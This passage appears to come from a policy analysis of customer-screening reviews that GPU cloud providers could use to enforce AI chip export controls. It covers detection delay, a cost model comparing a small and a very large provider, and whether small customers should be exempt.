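A reviewer might notice some evasions in one review and miss them in another. If reviews are T months apart and each has an independent chance q of catching the evasion, the average delay before detection is T/2 + T(1 − q)/q. With yearly reviews and q = 0.5, that is 6 + 12 = 18 months. A provider would then shorten the delay as much by improving the review as by doing it more often.

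Somebody also has to choose the review interval, T. US banks can still set their own under FinCEN's May 2026 guidance, according to *Provable Compliance* (2026). A cloud provider with the same freedom might choose a long interval, since it pays for the reviews and may lose a customer if it finds a problem.

### A cost model for two providers

The following model compares a small GPU provider with a very large one. It leaves out the signup check, which every design needs, so the signup-only design adds no cost. Every number in the table is an assumption.

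| Assumption | Small provider | Very large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Small customers, with 8 chips each | 200 | 50,000 |
| Large customers, with 500 chips each | 10 | 500 |
| Short check of a small customer | Half an hour | Half an hour |
| Full review of a large customer | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Staff cost per hour | $100 | $100 |
| Customers with a reportable event each year | 5% of small, 20% of large | 5% of small, 20% of large |
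| Customers with a usage alert each year | 2% of small, 50% of large | 2% of small, 50% of large |
| Work on each usage alert | Half an hour, plus a 20-hour review for one alert in ten | Half an hour, plus a 20-hour review for one alert in ten |
| Ownership data, per year | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Usage-alert software, per year | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Delay from each alert on a large customer | 100 chips idle for a day | 100 chips idle for a day |
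| Large customers who leave after a full review | 1 in 100, with 500 chips idle for a month | 1 in 100, with 500 chips idle for a month |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $2 | $2 |

At these rates a full review costs $2,000 in staff time, which is close to what banks report. In surveys by the software vendor Fenergo, the average cost of reviewing a corporate customer rose from $2,211 in 2022 (Fenergo) to $2,598 in 2023 (Corporate Compliance Insights, *Research*, 2023). A-Team Insight gives $2,656 for firms that manage more than $250 billion. The hours are less certain. *Corporate Digital Identity* (Ford, 2024) reports that banks spend an average of 51 hours on manual tasks when they take on a corporate client, but a repeat review should take less time. The hourly rate is close to the $102.30 that BIS used for its own staff in 2024. The subscription and software prices are guesses, because vendors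 generally negotiate them in private.

The model gives these yearly costs. The refresh row assumes a yearly check of every customer.

| Provider and design | Staff | Data and software | Delayed chips | Lost sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, refresh | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $73,000 | $103,000 |
| Small, event-driven | $4,500 | $20,000 | $0 | $14,600 | $39,100 |
| Small, usage-triggered | $2,250 | $50,000 | $24,000 | $3,650 | $79,900 |
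| Small, combination | $26,750 | $70,000 | $24,000 | $91,250 | $212,000 |
| Very large, refresh | $3,500,000 | $0 | $0 | $3,650,000 | $7,150,000 |
| Very large, event-driven | $325,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $730,000 | $1,555,000 |
| Very large, usage-triggered | $312,500 | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $182,500 | $3,695,000 |
| Very large, combination | $1,637,500 | $2,500,000 | $1,200,000 | $4,562,500 | $9,900,000 |

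If each provider rented out all its chips all year, the combination would cost less than 0.2 percent of revenue. The small provider would pay about $32 per chip and the very large one about $15. Data and software cost the small provider more per chip, and it also loses more sales per chip because large customers who might leave after a full review rent a bigger share of its chips. Setting up the system would also be a significant expense for the small provider. One 2024 industry estimate put it at more than $1 million, or nearly five years of the running costs here.

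The staffing looks manageable. The combination would take one employee at the small provider less than seven weeks a year, and would need about ten full-time employees at the very large one. By comparison, about half of the institutions in Fenergo's 2022 survey had 1,500 to 2,500 people working on KYC. Banks have to review far more kinds of customer, so this suggests only that a cloud provider could do the job with a much smaller team.

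Lost sales are the largest and least certain cost of the combination for both providers. Fenergo's *Global Financial Institutions Struggle with Rising Client Losses and Compliance Costs* (2025) reports that 70 percent of firms had lost clients in the past year because taking them on was too slow, and that about 10 percent of applicants gave up. Fenergo sells systems that speed up this process, and its figures concern new clients. An existing cloud customer would have to move its data and software to leave, so it would probably tolerate more inconvenience. If one in ten still left after a full review, the small provider's yearly cost would rise from $212,000 to about $1 million.

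A provider can avoid much of this by checking what it can without involving the customer. A half-hour register search on each large customer every three months would cost the small provider $2,000 a year and the very large one $100,000. It would cut the average delay in finding a recorded sale from 6 months to 1.5 months, plus the time the register takes to update. The provider could then limit the 20-hour review to customers whose records had changed, though it would lose the chance to ask other customers who else uses their chips.

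### Should small customers be exempt?

Under the cost model, small customers get only a short check. If the very large provider gave all 50,000 of them a full review, it would spend another $100 million a year on staff. A student who rents one GPU for 100 hours pays $200, a tenth of what the review would cost. The provider would have to turn such customers away or charge other customers for their reviews.

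Egan and Heim give the best argument that an exemption would also miss little. They expect most customers to use either far less computing than the most advanced developers or about as much, so a threshold between the two groups would catch the important projects and exempt almost everyone else. The burden would fall on companies that can afford it, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Egan and Heim also argue that collecting information on every AI model would give the government too much to be useful.

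*Governing Through the Cloud* adds that heavier requirements could keep smaller companies out of the market and concentrate more power in the largest cloud providers. It says rules that apply only to very large workloads would probably have little effect on competition. BIS also says the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and paperwork for every small customer would hinder that.

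The best argument against an exemption is that resellers and thieves often use small accounts. Anthropic's accusation involved roughly 24,000 accounts, none of which needed to be large. On a GPU service, 95 accounts with eight H100s each would together exceed the limit in the November rule. Evaders can also stay just below a published threshold, as US banks found when they had to report cash transactions above $10,000. *Governing Through the Cloud* accepts that use below a threshold can reveal worrying trends and customers who are splitting their work.

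Small amounts of compute can also be dangerous in themselves. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing massive amounts of compute. They would address these models through other safeguards, because a compute threshold low enough to include them would cover a huge number of harmless projects.

The disagreement depends partly on what the rule is for. Somebody training one of the most advanced models gets little use from hundreds of separate small accounts, so exempting small accounts does little harm if the main aim is to catch that kind of training. It does more harm if the government also wants to stop restricted users from running finished models, or hackers from renting a few servers. Egan and Heim's argument about the gap is much stronger for a threshold of 10^26 operations than for the November limit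 of 757 H100s, because many ordinary companies may rent a few hundred chips.

A provider could exempt small customers from full reviews but still count their chips and screen their names against sanctions lists. Its software could look for accounts that share a payment card or login address, or whose machines exchange heavy traffic, and treat them as one customer. If the group passed the threshold, an employee would start a full review. This would remove most of the cost of including small customers. However, the provider would have to keep personal data on many innocent people, and a careful reseller could use different cards and addresses.

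Exempting small providers would be riskier. The small provider in the model has 6,600 chips, which, if they were H100s, would be almost nine times as many as a Chinese-owned customer can rent in one overseas data centre before the provider needs a licence. Small providers would pay about twice as much per chip under the model, though, so they have a fair claim to cheaper tools or more time to comply.
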